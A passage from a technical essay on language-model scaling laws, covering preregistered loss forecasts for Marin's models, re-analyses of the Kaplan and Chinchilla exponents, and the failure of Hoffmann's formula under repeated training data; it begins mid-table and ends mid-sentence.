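| 16 million | 4.7 | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | 10% |
| 35 million | 10 | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | 4% |
| 67 million | 19 | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | 0.5% |
| 126 million | 37 | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | 0.1% |
| 397 million | 113 | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | 2% |

By this measure the forecasts were good except the one for the 16-million-parameter model, which was mediocre even though it was the shortest extrapolation. The measured loss fell by 0.0276 between the smallest and the largest of the five models, while the formula predicted a fall of 0.0240, so it understated the benefit of a larger model by about 13 per cent. The headline figure of 0.66 per cent does not show this error.

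Any such score needs to be compared with the ordinary variation between runs. If two runs with the same recipe and different random seeds differ by 0.2 per cent, a miss of 0.2 per cent is as good as any formula can do, and a miss of 0.02 per cent would be luck. The repeated Delphi runs allow that comparison, but a second run of a model the size of GPT-4 or Marin's 535B would cost too much.

### When the run changes after the forecast

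Unlike Delphi's forecast, Marin's 535B forecast can fail only if the final Paloma loss is too high. Open Athena wrote that the team would keep improving the model while it trained, and that the prediction would therefore serve as "a lower bound on performance", which means an upper bound on loss. If the final loss is below the forecast, the team can attribute the difference to its improvements, however large the difference is.

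This makes a precise forecast closer to a directional one. In the example law, someone who had seen the losses at 0.1 and 1 unit might reasonably expect a loss anywhere between 1.68 (the same gain for every further tenfold increase) and 2.70 (no further gain) at 300 units. A forecast of 2.13, give or take 0.02, rules out 96 per cent of that range and can score up to 0.96 on Meehl's index. A forecast of "2.13 or lower" rules out only 56 per cent and can score at most 0.56, which is hardly better than an ordinary prediction that the loss will go down.

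On the loss curve, Dial marks five changes that the team made to the run. Two altered the data mixture, two extended the context (first from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, then to 65,000), and one replaced the software that sends tokens to the experts. According to Wojdyla, the original software gave each expert a fixed capacity and dropped 3.4 per cent of token-to-expert assignments. A replacement that drops fewer assignments could lower the loss without any increase in scale.

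The test remains partly two-sided. Paloma is a fixed collection of text, so unlike with training loss, changing the training data does not change the text used to measure the loss. The team also made the changes to make the finished model more useful, not to improve its Paloma score. Extra training on code and on records of software agents at work might make the model worse at predicting ordinary web pages, so the final loss could have been above the forecast, an outcome the team had publicly staked its reputation on avoiding.

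A team that wants to improve a run partway through could still test the scaling law precisely. It could publish a forecast for the loss at the last step before the first change, when the run still follows the registered recipe. It could also make the same changes at the same relative points in a series of small runs and fit the law to those. The changes would then be part of the recipe, and the forecast for the final loss could have upper and lower bounds.

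### Deviations as faults

A more general objection to every forecast described so far is that developers adjust the recipe until their small runs scale smoothly. They then choose the recipe that scales best, rather than testing whether the loss of a given recipe follows a power law. If a large run departs from the predicted curve, they look for a bug.

Dial, writing for Marin, says a preregistered forecast only means something if the team puts effort into "tuning the forecast" and launches an architecture that it trusts to scale predictably. After two mixture-of-experts runs without loss spikes, the team wanted to see a larger advantage before adopting any design very different from its own. It set the learning rate for the 535B model with a separate fitted formula, in which the rate falls with the number of training tokens (exponent 0.346) and the width of the network (exponent 0.345). Each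 doubling of the tokens lowers the rate by about a fifth. The forecast of the final loss therefore depends on two extrapolations, one for the loss and one for the learning rate.

Other laboratories work similarly. Microsoft AI (2026) describes a "scaling-focused framework" for the modelling decisions behind MAI-Thinking-1, a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Hestness and colleagues had already done more tuning in 2017 when their largest language models deviated from the power-law trend. OpenAI's report attributes the power law to "properly-trained" models. If a model counts as properly trained only when its loss lies on the curve, no result can contradict the law.

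A scaling-law forecast is valuable because it can alert engineers to a problem during training. A training run lasts for weeks or months, and its loss falls smoothly whether the run is healthy or a few per cent worse than it should be. Without an expected value, engineers have nothing to compare the loss with. OpenAI said it made its GPT-4 forecast to verify that its optimisation infrastructure scaled.

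Marin trained an earlier model without that preparation. In 2025 it scaled up the recipe of an 8-billion-parameter model to train a 32-billion-parameter one, and the loss became unstable after 70,000 to 80,000 steps. Hall recalls that the team had more or less guessed the settings. The engineers rescued the run by changing the architecture partway through, chiefly by normalising some of the quantities inside the attention layers. Spikes in the loss made the instability visible. When the loss instead settles smoothly at too high a level, a forecast is the only way to notice the problem without using much extra compute.

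The faults that Dial found in the small runs before the 535B launch suggest how real such bugs are:

- In about one run in ten, roughly once every 10,000 steps, the size of the output layer's weights collapsed because of a numerical error in a calculation split across processors.
- The layer that converts tokens into vectors seemed healthy at the chosen learning rate, with its largest gradient spike at 6 times the median. At 1.2 times that rate the largest spike was about 60 times the median, and at 1.4 times the rate about 700 times.
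- Without a small penalty on the size of the model's outputs, the loss blew up in overtrained runs.

The first fault shows the difference between a diagnosis and an excuse. The engineers could see the collapse in the weights, trace it to one calculation and replace that calculation, and none of this depended on the scaling law being true. "The learning rate must have been slightly wrong" is an excuse until somebody corrects the learning rate and the loss returns to the curve. The second fault shows that smooth small runs can be misleading, because the instability was present at a scale where the chosen setting concealed it.

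Some outcomes would still count against the law under this practice. The clearest would be a run that follows its registered recipe but ends with a loss well above the forecast, and either a thorough search finds no fault or fixing the fault leaves the loss unchanged. A series of misses in the same direction that grow with the extrapolation ratio would suggest that the functional form is wrong, since unrelated bugs would not produce this pattern.

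A loss well below the forecast, in a run that nobody altered, would be just as damaging to the law. Bugs generally make models worse, and the team can check for the main exception, test text leaking into the training data. Blaming bugs can therefore explain away only losses above the forecast. Reading the 535B forecast as a lower bound explains away losses below it too, and a team that always does both has left no result that could refute its formula. Marin avoided this with Delphi by forecasting a single number, publishing the recipe and releasing the runs for others to inspect. How risky the 535B forecast is depends on how the team explains the gap between the registered Paloma score and the final one.

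## Re-analyses that changed the fitted exponents

Developers would choose different model sizes depending on which of the two best-known scaling laws they followed. For training compute C, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 under Kaplan's rule and about C^0.50 under Hoffmann's, so the number of training tokens grows as C^0.27 and about C^0.50, respectively.

With 1,000 times the compute, a developer following Kaplan's rule would use 155 times as many parameters and 6.5 times as many tokens, while one following Hoffmann's rule would use 32 times as many of each. A developer who starts at 20 tokens per parameter would stay at 20 under Hoffmann's rule and end up below one under Kaplan's.

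Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, give Kaplan's law with its constants:

N = 1.3 × 10^9 · (C / 8.64 × 10^19)^0.73

Kaplan's law gives about 820 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens for the 5.9 × 10^23 operations that DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By then, Kaplan's law had already influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. In 2024, two groups independently worked out why Kaplan's law and DeepMind's disagreed.

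### Parameters missing from the count

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the disagreement to the way Kaplan's team counted parameters. A language model's embedding layer is a table that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left this table out of both the parameter count and the compute. The table grows in proportion to the width of the network, while the rest of the model grows roughly as the cube of the width, because developers add layers as they widen a network. From the models in Hoffmann's sweep, Pearce and Song estimated the total as

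N_total = N + 47,491 · N^(1/3)

where N is the count without embeddings. For an N of one billion, the embeddings add about 5 per cent. For an N of one million they add 4.7 million, so Kaplan's count misses more than four fifths of the model. Many models in Kaplan's sweep were small enough for this to matter.

Leaving embedding parameters out of the count inflates the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Under Hoffmann's loss formula, the best model size grows with compute C as C^(β/(α + β)), where α is the exponent for model size and β is the exponent for data. When embeddings make up most of a model, its total size grows only as the cube root of the counted parameters N. The model-size term in the loss then shrinks as N^(−α/3) instead of N^(−α), and the best counted size grows as C^(β/(α/3 + β)). With α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, from a later refit of the formula, the exponent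 rises from 0.51 to 0.76. When embeddings are neither negligible nor dominant, the relation is not a power law, although a power law can fit part of it fairly well.

To check the argument, Pearce and Song generated loss curves from the Chinchilla formula for 20 model sizes that cover Kaplan's range. They measured size and compute as Kaplan's team had, and fitted an exponent of 0.74 with Hoffmann's constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and fitted an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

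Hoffmann's team had instead blamed Kaplan's learning-rate schedule for the gap between the two groups' exponents. In Pearce and Song's small runs, switching from Kaplan's type of schedule to Hoffmann's raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, which is a small change and in the wrong direction to explain the gap.

Pearce and Song gave a similar explanation for the difference in the loss exponents. Kaplan's exponent for loss against compute was a little over 0.05, while the Chinchilla formula implies 0.155 for the part of the loss above the floor. When they fitted a power law without a floor to their simulated Chinchilla losses, at Kaplan's scale and with his way of counting parameters, they got 0.066 to 0.069. Much of the apparent disagreement about how fast loss falls with compute came from the choice of equation.

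### Settings that should have changed with scale

Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result with new training runs and then corrected its faults one at a time. They analysed more than 900 runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on two datasets of web text. The table shows the exponent for the best model size after each change. Each row keeps the changes above it, except that the last row drops the learning-rate decay.

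| Change to Kaplan's method | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The last layer turns the model's internal vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left out the compute this layer uses, and so understated the total by about 10 per cent for the larger models and by up to 90 per cent for the smallest. This overlaps with Pearce and Song's diagnosis, because in Kaplan's models the same table served as both the embedding layer and the last layer. Looking up a vector in the table takes almost no compute, but multiplying by the whole table at the end takes much more.

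Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises gradually to its full value. Kaplan's team used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. Many small models would have reached their best number of tokens before the warmup ended, so they needed extra tokens to get past it. Once models were large enough to avoid this problem, the best number of tokens grew only slowly, and most additional compute seemed best used on model size. Porian and colleagues instead set the warmup length in tokens equal to the model's number of parameters.

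The remaining correction is to the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between parameter updates. Kaplan's team used about 524,000 tokens per update at every scale, which leaves a small compute-optimal model with only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues fitted rules for the best batch size and learning rate at each model size, and adjusted how strongly the optimiser smooths its estimate of noise. With these settings, the best ratio of tokens to parameters on RefinedWeb stayed between 14 and 16 across the whole range of compute, whereas it had ranged from 8 to 1,536 in the reproduction of Kaplan's method.

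Kaplan's team had noticed the batch-size problem and corrected for it by calculation, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to the published 0.73. When Porian and colleagues used tuned settings but left the last layer uncounted and kept the long warmup, they got 0.717. Those two faults are therefore enough to explain the published gap between 0.73 and 0.50. Pearce and Song attributed nearly all of the gap to the counting error alone, but they used about a thousandth of the compute and did not examine the warmup.

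The corrected exponent is less settled than the table suggests. Porian and colleagues knew the value they were trying to explain, so they may have stopped removing faults too early, once their answer matched it. Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimiser each lowered the loss of small models by up to 0.5, which is good evidence for these corrections because a lower loss at the same compute is an improvement whatever it does to the exponent. The learning rate is harder to defend. The final result uses a constant rate, which gives a clearly higher loss than a decaying one, so few developers would choose this recipe. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported a different exponent, 0.578, on OpenWebText2, perhaps because its runs repeated some of the data.

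In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) emphasised tuning almost exclusively. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable fits, but the number of hyperparameter configurations tried at each scale mattered much more. With 4 configurations no scaling law was visible, with 64 it was visible but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Small models need a larger search because good configurations are rarer for them. About 8 per cent of random configurations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, against 28 per cent at 134 million.

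This contradicts the 2024 diagnoses less than it seems to, because Lourie and colleagues asked whether the formula predicts the loss of a larger model, while Pearce and Song asked how to divide compute. For example, learning-rate decay barely changed the exponent for model size in either 2024 study, yet it cut Lourie and colleagues' squared error on the test model by 98 per cent.

Kaplan's loss curve was also more accurate than his advice about model size. Porian and colleagues found that his method and the fully corrected one give nearly the same curve of best loss against compute. The long warmup and large batches made the loss too high, and leaving the last layer out of the count made the compute too low. These two errors almost cancelled, although Meehl thought unrelated errors were unlikely to offset each other in this way.

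### The Chinchilla formula refitted

Hoffmann's advice held up in these studies, but one of the three calculations behind it did not. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI tried to replicate the fit of the five-constant loss formula. They did not have the original data, so they extracted it from a chart in Hoffmann's paper, reading model size and compute from the position of each dot and the loss from its colour. They recovered 245 of the 400 or more runs, with each loss accurate to about 0.01. They excluded five runs that used very little data for the model's size, which the formula fits badly.

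| Constant | Hoffmann's fit | Refit | Refit with the five outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 1.89 |
| A (model size) | 406 | 482 | 463 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.345 |
| B (data) | 411 | 2,085 | 12,530 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.452 |
| Exponent for best model size | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.512 |

The published formula gave an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size, although DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20. The refit gives about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann's other two methods. The large disagreement between Hoffmann's three methods at high compute therefore came mostly from a faulty fit, not from the form of the equation.

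Besiroglu and colleagues found that the Chinchilla paper printed the data exponent β as 0.28, while a comment in its source file gives 0.2849. The rounding raises the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. For a model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the printed constants give a loss of 2.58 and the unrounded ones 2.53.

The other fault was that the optimiser averaged the errors over all the runs instead of summing them, as one of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed. Averaging made each improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the optimiser hit its stopping threshold before it reached the best constants.

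The same fault explains why the reported confidence interval was so narrow. Hoffmann's team put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455. Such an interval comes from refitting the formula to many resampled versions of the data and recording how much the constants vary. The optimiser stopped early every time, so the constants hardly moved from their starting values. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated an 80 per cent interval about 0.05 wide, some fifty times wider, and calculated that Hoffmann's precision would have required roughly 600,000 training runs. Even the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues is compatible with an optimal ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10^26 operations.

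The last two columns of the table show which constants are reliable. Adding five runs to a set of 240 multiplies B by six and raises the floor from 1.82 to 1.89, but the exponent for the best model size stays at 0.51. A forecast or theory that relies on the floor alone therefore depends on a number that a few runs can change. The advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data is more robust, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that it also held under deliberate changes to the method.

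### Errors that come from the fitting method

Many developers prefer Hoffmann's method of fitting parabolas to sweeps at fixed compute, because it avoids a difficult optimisation. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that this method gives biased answers even on perfect data.

A parabola fitted to loss against model size at a fixed budget can misplace the minimum, because a parabola is symmetrical and the loss curve usually is not. At a fixed budget, a larger model lowers the model-size term and raises the data term. If α and β are equal, both sides of the curve are equally steep and the parabola finds the true minimum. If they differ, one side is steeper and the parabola's minimum shifts. Czech and colleagues generated losses without noise from the Chinchilla formula, at budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 operations, and extrapolated to 10^24. When the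 model sizes ranged from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best one, the recommended number of tokens was 5 per cent too low. For a formula in which α is three times β, it was 23 per cent too low. The shift is the same at every budget, so the fitted exponent is correct and only the constant in front of it is wrong.

Misplaced sweeps cause a worse error. Researchers have to guess where each loss curve's minimum lies before training. If their guesses get worse as the compute budget grows, the fitted exponent is wrong, and the error increases the further the fit is extrapolated. In the simulations, the combined errors reached 35 per cent at 10^24 operations. Czech and colleagues saw signs of misplaced sweeps in the published curves for Chinchilla, DeepSeek's model and Meta's Llama 3.

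For the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, the parabola method recommended about 60 per cent more tokens than a direct fit of the loss formula to the same points. Following that recommendation wastes an estimated 6.5 per cent of the compute, worth 1.4 million dollars (90 per cent interval 0.4 to 2.9 million). The waste was measured against another fitted formula, though, and nobody has trained the alternative model. The two methods agreed after off-centre sweeps and nearly flat valleys were removed from the data.

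Fitting all five constants directly avoids the parabola, but an optimiser can stop at almost any value of A or B. When Czech and colleagues altered either constant in another test on perfect data, the overall error barely changed. They therefore search only over α and β, because once those two are set, ordinary least squares gives the best E, A and B exactly.

### Runs at too few ratios of tokens to parameters

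Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, studied sweeps in which every model gets the same number of tokens per parameter, so data and model size always rise together. If α and β are also nearly equal, the terms for model size and data shrink at nearly the same rate. Only their sum can then be estimated from the loss, and no optimiser can recover the constants in each term separately.

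Suppose that α and β are both 0.35 and every run in the sweep uses 20 tokens per parameter. The removable loss is then (A + B/20^0.35)/N^0.35, or about (A + B/2.85)/N^0.35. A fit with A = 500 and B = 2,000 and a fit with A = 900 and B = 859 both give a numerator of about 1,201, so they predict the same loss for every run in the sweep and for any larger run at the same ratio. At 200 tokens per parameter, the numerators become 813 and 1,034, so the second fit predicts 27 per cent more removable loss than the first.

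A sweep like this can forecast the loss of a larger run at the same ratio very well and still be nearly useless for choosing a different ratio. This limitation matters for heavily overtrained models such as Marin's Snowball. A correct loss forecast is therefore weak evidence for the individual constants used to make it.

Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters. In 97.3 per cent of comparisons, sweeps that varied model size and token count independently of each other predicted held-out losses better than sweeps restricted to 12 fixed ratios of the two. They also derived a test that researchers can apply to a sweep's design before training, using only the planned ratios and a rough value for the data exponent. Of 24 published designs, 13 failed. Hoffmann's design, with 151 ratios between 0.04 and 341, passed easily. Most of the failures were mild,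 and Kricheli and colleagues say they mean that the split between model size and data is poorly determined, not that the fit is unusable. Their models were small and used a single architecture.

### Two laws that part beyond the data

Uncertainty in the constants causes the largest prediction errors far from the sweep. The hypothetical law used so far has a floor of 1.7, a scale factor of 1.0 and an exponent of 0.15. An alternative law could have a floor of 2.0, a scale factor of 0.7 and an exponent of 0.2345.

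| Compute | Loss with floor 1.7 | Loss with floor 2.0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.700 | 2.700 | 0% |
| 3.2 | 2.541 | 2.534 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 2.408 | 2.408 | 0% |
| 100 | 2.201 | 2.238 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 2.055 | 2.139 | 4.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.951 | 2.081 | 6.6% |

Between 1 and 10 units of compute, the two laws never differ by more than 0.3 per cent, which ordinary variation between runs could hide, but their exponents differ by more than half. Reaching a loss of 2.0 would take about 3,000 units under the law with the lower floor and would be impossible under the other. A higher floor allows a steeper early descent, so the floor, scale factor and exponent can all change together while the curve through the data barely changes. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, describe the same coupling and add that an error in the exponent widens the forecast range in proportion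 to the logarithm of the distance from the sweep. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) uses the term *Rashomon effect* for scaling laws that fit the runs almost equally well and then diverge at scale.

Hoffmann's fit and Besiroglu's refit both give a loss of 2.53 for a model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, but they diverge at larger scales. They give 1.92 and 1.97, respectively, for Chinchilla, and 1.74 and 1.84 for a model with ten trillion parameters trained on 200 trillion tokens.

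*Skaling* (2026) uses existing sweeps to measure how a scaling law's error grows outside the range it was fitted to. On one large set of runs, the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5 per cent of the variation in loss, but its error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. When fitted to a sparser selection of the same runs, the formula still explained 95 per cent of the variation, but its error far outside the range was four times as large as with the full set. A high share of explained variation is therefore a poor guide to how well a law extrapolates.

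Most published scaling laws come without an uncertainty range. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) criticise this in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, and note that a flat stretch of a curve can mean either that the loss has reached its floor or that a steep fall has yet to begin. They trained a network on artificial scaling curves to predict a range of plausible continuations. This range depends on which artificial curves they chose to include.

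A remedy that takes less compute is to extend the sweep downwards. At 0.1 units the two laws in the table give 3.11 and 3.20, a gap of nearly 3 per cent. But Kaplan's team drew wrong conclusions from very small models, which also need the most tuning, so an analyst who relies on them may replace one error with another.

### Refuted predictions and mistaken fits

Kaplan's law accurately described his own sweep. Porian and colleagues got an exponent close to his raw 0.88 when they used the same batch size, warmup and compute accounting. Part of the later revision corrected his team's miscounting of compute. Another part came from changing warmup and batch size with scale, whereas his team had used the same settings for every model.

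Kaplan's law was still a prediction about large models, and it failed when Hoffmann's team tested the two recommended sizes against each other. The change in method does not fully excuse the error, because the faults in Kaplan's method matter less at larger scales. The last layer becomes a negligible share of the model, 1.6 billion tokens of warmup become a small part of the run, and poor settings do less harm. A team that had kept Kaplan's method and trained ever larger models would probably have seen the exponent fall from 0.73 towards 0.5. A single power law for the best model size was therefore wrong outside the range Kaplan tested, even with the original method.

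The Chinchilla refit is different because no training run had contradicted the formula. Hoffmann's team had made a computing error, and the refit used the same runs and equation. The refit refuted only the confidence interval, and Hoffmann's paper already contained the evidence against that interval, since the other two methods gave exponents of 0.49 and 0.50. Czech and colleagues also corrected estimates when no large run had gone wrong.

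Errors in dividing compute between parameters and training tokens can go unnoticed for a long time because the loss changes little near the optimal split. By the refitted formula, a model trained with Chinchilla's compute at the mistaken 70 tokens per parameter would have a loss only 0.004, or 0.2 per cent, above the optimum, though removing that difference would take about 17 per cent more compute. Kaplan's allocation of 820 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens would raise the loss by about 0.06, which would take more than six times the compute to recover. The true increase is probably larger, because the formula underestimates the loss of models trained on so little data. For Llama 3, the estimated 6.5 per cent of compute wasted would raise the loss by roughly 0.001. Two runs with different random seeds could easily differ by more than that, so even a pair of full-scale training runs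 might not show which allocation was better.

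## Experiments in which the power law failed to hold

The re-analyses by Porian, Besiroglu and others changed the constants of a scaling law but kept its equation. In several other controlled experiments, no constants could have made the equation fit, because the loss rose where it can only fall under Hoffmann's formula. Most of these experiments involved training on a limited amount of text. Reinforcement learning after pretraining also needs a different curve, because its usual measure is a success rate, which cannot exceed 1.

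### Repeating the same text

Hoffmann's formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, assumes that each of the D training tokens is new. Developers increasingly break this assumption. *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, by Kim, Kotha and colleagues, cites estimates that web text grows by 3 per cent a year while the compute used for pretraining quadruples. When the text runs out, the simplest response is to train for more than one epoch, or full pass through the text.

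Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, kept the formula but replaced D with an effective amount of data:

D̂ = U · (1 + R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra epochs after the first, and R* is a fitted constant. If R* were 10, the first extra epoch would be worth 95 per cent of a fresh dataset of the same size. Ten extra epochs would be worth 6.3 fresh datasets, and no number of extra epochs could be worth more than 10. Muennighoff's team made a similar correction to N, the number of parameters, for models too large for their data. They concluded that repeating data helps and that scaling laws continue to hold over several epochs, with diminishing returns.

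The equation fitted by Muennighoff's team can predict that loss levels off, but not that it rises. When Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, the loss on held-out text fell for some epochs and then rose. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports the same rise. It happens because the model overfits, learning details of its training text that do not carry over to other text. According to Kim and colleagues, Muennighoff's team acknowledged the discrepancy and removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting. The equation therefore fits well partly because most of the runs that contradicted it were left out.

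Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured what was missing. They fitted Hoffmann's formula to single-epoch runs, used it to predict multi-epoch runs as though every token were new, and plotted the difference between the measured and predicted losses. The excess grew faster than in proportion to the number of repeats. It was also larger for larger models and for smaller datasets. They added it to the formula as a fourth term:

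L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ

With a single epoch, R is zero and the formula reduces to Hoffmann's. With more epochs, repeated tokens count as fully useful in the third term, but the fourth term adds a penalty for them.

Lovelace and colleagues then used each law to decide how to spend a fixed budget, and trained the models chosen this way. The table shows the result for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, with the reported perplexities converted to losses.

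| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

The three recommended configurations ranked in the same order in two tests with smaller budgets. The winning model in the table was more than twice as large as any in the sweep, so recommending it required extrapolation. However, the test compared only those three configurations, and a fourth might have beaten them all.

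### An upturn that depends on the recipe

How strongly a model overfits depends on the training recipe as well as the data. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, discourages memorisation and is usually set to 0.1. When Lovelace and colleagues raised it to 1.0, the overfitting coefficient P in the simplest version of their law fell by about 70 per cent.

Kim and colleagues went further and searched for the best weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs at each of four model sizes. The largest models needed more than 30 times the usual weight decay. With these settings the loss fell steadily with model size again, and the team fitted

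L(N) = 3.431 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. This is an ordinary power law with a floor, and it covers models up to 140 times larger than Hoffmann's rule would recommend for so little text. The fit has three constants and only four points, so it could hardly have failed. The floor also has a different meaning here. By averaging the predictions of many models trained independently on the same 200 million tokens, a method known as ensembling, the team lowered the estimated floor to 3.17. A floor that falls when the method improves cannot be the inherent unpredictability of text.

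Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, worked out what Lovelace's law implies for larger budgets. With 100 million unique tokens, the best predicted loss falls until the budget reaches between 10^18 and 10^19 operations, then rises. Once the text is fixed, extra compute has to go into a larger model or more epochs, and both increase the overfitting term. The rise cannot be a limit on what developers can achieve, because they can leave excess compute unused. Baron and colleagues attributed it partly to Lovelace's fixed weight decay, which left the larger runs badly under-regularised.

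They fitted power laws to the best settings themselves. In their fit, a model with ten times the parameters needs about 2.5 times the weight decay, and doubling the epochs calls for about 1.6 times as much. They also added a term to Lovelace's law for the gain from ensembling M models:

−F/(N^ν·U^ε·R^ρ) · (1 − 1/M)^μ

Here R counts all epochs, including the first. Baron's team tested the new law at budgets up to 12 times the largest in their sweep. At 10^20 operations, the recipe with both changes reached a loss below 3.20, while the earlier recipe's best was 3.35. The law's prediction failed for a third recipe, which adjusted the settings but trained only one model. As the budget grew, the measured loss moved away from the prediction and eventually rose. The team suspects that this recipe needed models or epoch counts far beyond any in the sweep. The failure is informative because the law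 had nine constants for a single model and was fitted to runs with carefully tuned settings.

### Three structural faults

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, treat overfitting as one of three faults in Hoffmann's formula:

- The loss has no upper limit. A model that guesses evenly among 32,000 possible tokens has a loss of ln 32,000, or 10.4, and a model that has learned nothing should do about that badly. For a billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 tokens, Hoffmann's printed constants give a loss of about 61.
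- The formula cannot represent overfitting. With the data fixed, a larger model always has a lower predicted loss.
- The formula uses a single number for data, so it cannot distinguish ten billion different tokens from one billion tokens seen ten times. It therefore has no way to increase training compute while keeping both the model and the dataset fixed.

Their replacement separates the unique data D from the total data T that the model sees, repeats included:

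L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and the type of loss determines it before any fitting. The three parts of h represent an undersized model, too little training, and overfitting. The loss approaches L₀ when h is large. When h is small, h/(1 + h) is almost equal to h, and for a single epoch with plenty of data the equation reduces to Hoffmann's.

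Bryant and Liu's equation differs from Lovelace's on the effect of extra epochs. In Bryant and Liu's version, more training always lowers the loss, because the overfitting term does not contain T. The equations differ because Lovelace's team recorded the loss at the end of training, while Bryant and Liu recorded the lowest loss at any point in the run, so a model that gets worse late in training keeps its earlier score. Anyone who uses either law has to measure the loss the way that law's team did.

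Bryant and Liu fitted several formulas to nine sweeps, five of them published language-model sweeps, and left out roughly the 10 per cent of runs that used the most compute. The table gives the errors in predicting the left-out runs for the five language-model sweeps. An error of 0.01 is about 1 per cent of the loss.

| Sweep | Hoffmann's formula | Alabdulmohsin's formula | Broken law, two bends | Bryant and Liu |
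|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's own runs | 0.023 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.008 |
| Muennighoff's repeated data | 0.093 | 0.094 | 0.095 | 0.060 |
| Heavily overtrained models | 0.037 | 0.121 | 0.127 | 0.014 |
| Porian's runs with a Kaplan-style schedule | 0.098 | 0.112 | 0.122 | 0.063 |
| A large open sweep from 2025 | 0.022 | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.005 |

Their equation had the lowest error on all five, but it lost two of the 18 comparisons across all nine sweeps. On a set of simple children's stories, its error on high-compute runs was 0.183, more than twice that of Muennighoff's law. The runs had finished before the test. Even the best formula missed by about 6 per cent on repeated data, far more than the 0.2 per cent that Marin reported for Delphi. Baron and colleagues compared the replacements on their own runs and generally found that Lovelace's form fitted best, so researchers have not settled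 on a successor to Hoffmann's formula.

### Selecting text instead of repeating it

Error can also fall faster than a power law when developers choose better training data. In *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), Sorscher and colleagues argued that error falls slowly under a power law because most randomly chosen new examples resemble ones the model already handles. They showed in a simple mathematical model of learning that error could fall exponentially with the number of examples if the developer ranked the examples with a good score and discarded the least useful. The most useful examples are the hardest when data is plentiful and the easiest when it is scarce. When the researchers trained image classifiers on selected subsets, the error fell faster than a power law.

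The exponential result relates error to the number of examples the developer keeps, not to the size of the original pool. The developer must discard a larger share as the pool grows, so the pool must grow much faster than the selected set. If the developer discards a fixed share at every scale, the power law eventually returns. The result also depends on the quality of the score used to select examples. Sorscher's team found that most existing scores worked poorly on ImageNet, a set of more than a million labelled photographs, and developed a less expensive one that needs no labels.

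Goyal and colleagues found in 2024 that the best filter for training models on web-scale image-caption pairs depends on the compute available. A strict filter leaves a small, high-quality dataset that loses value as a long run repeats it, until lower-quality pairs the model has not seen become more useful. Their law assumes that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction δ of the one before, so n examples can never be worth more than n/(1 − δ) fresh ones. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* disputes this limit for the reason already described. The filter is therefore part of the training recipe, and making it stricter with scale would invalidate a forecast even if it improved the model.

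### Equations with bends

Another response to these failures is an equation that can bend. Caballero and colleagues proposed a "broken" scaling law in 2022, which joins several power laws smoothly:

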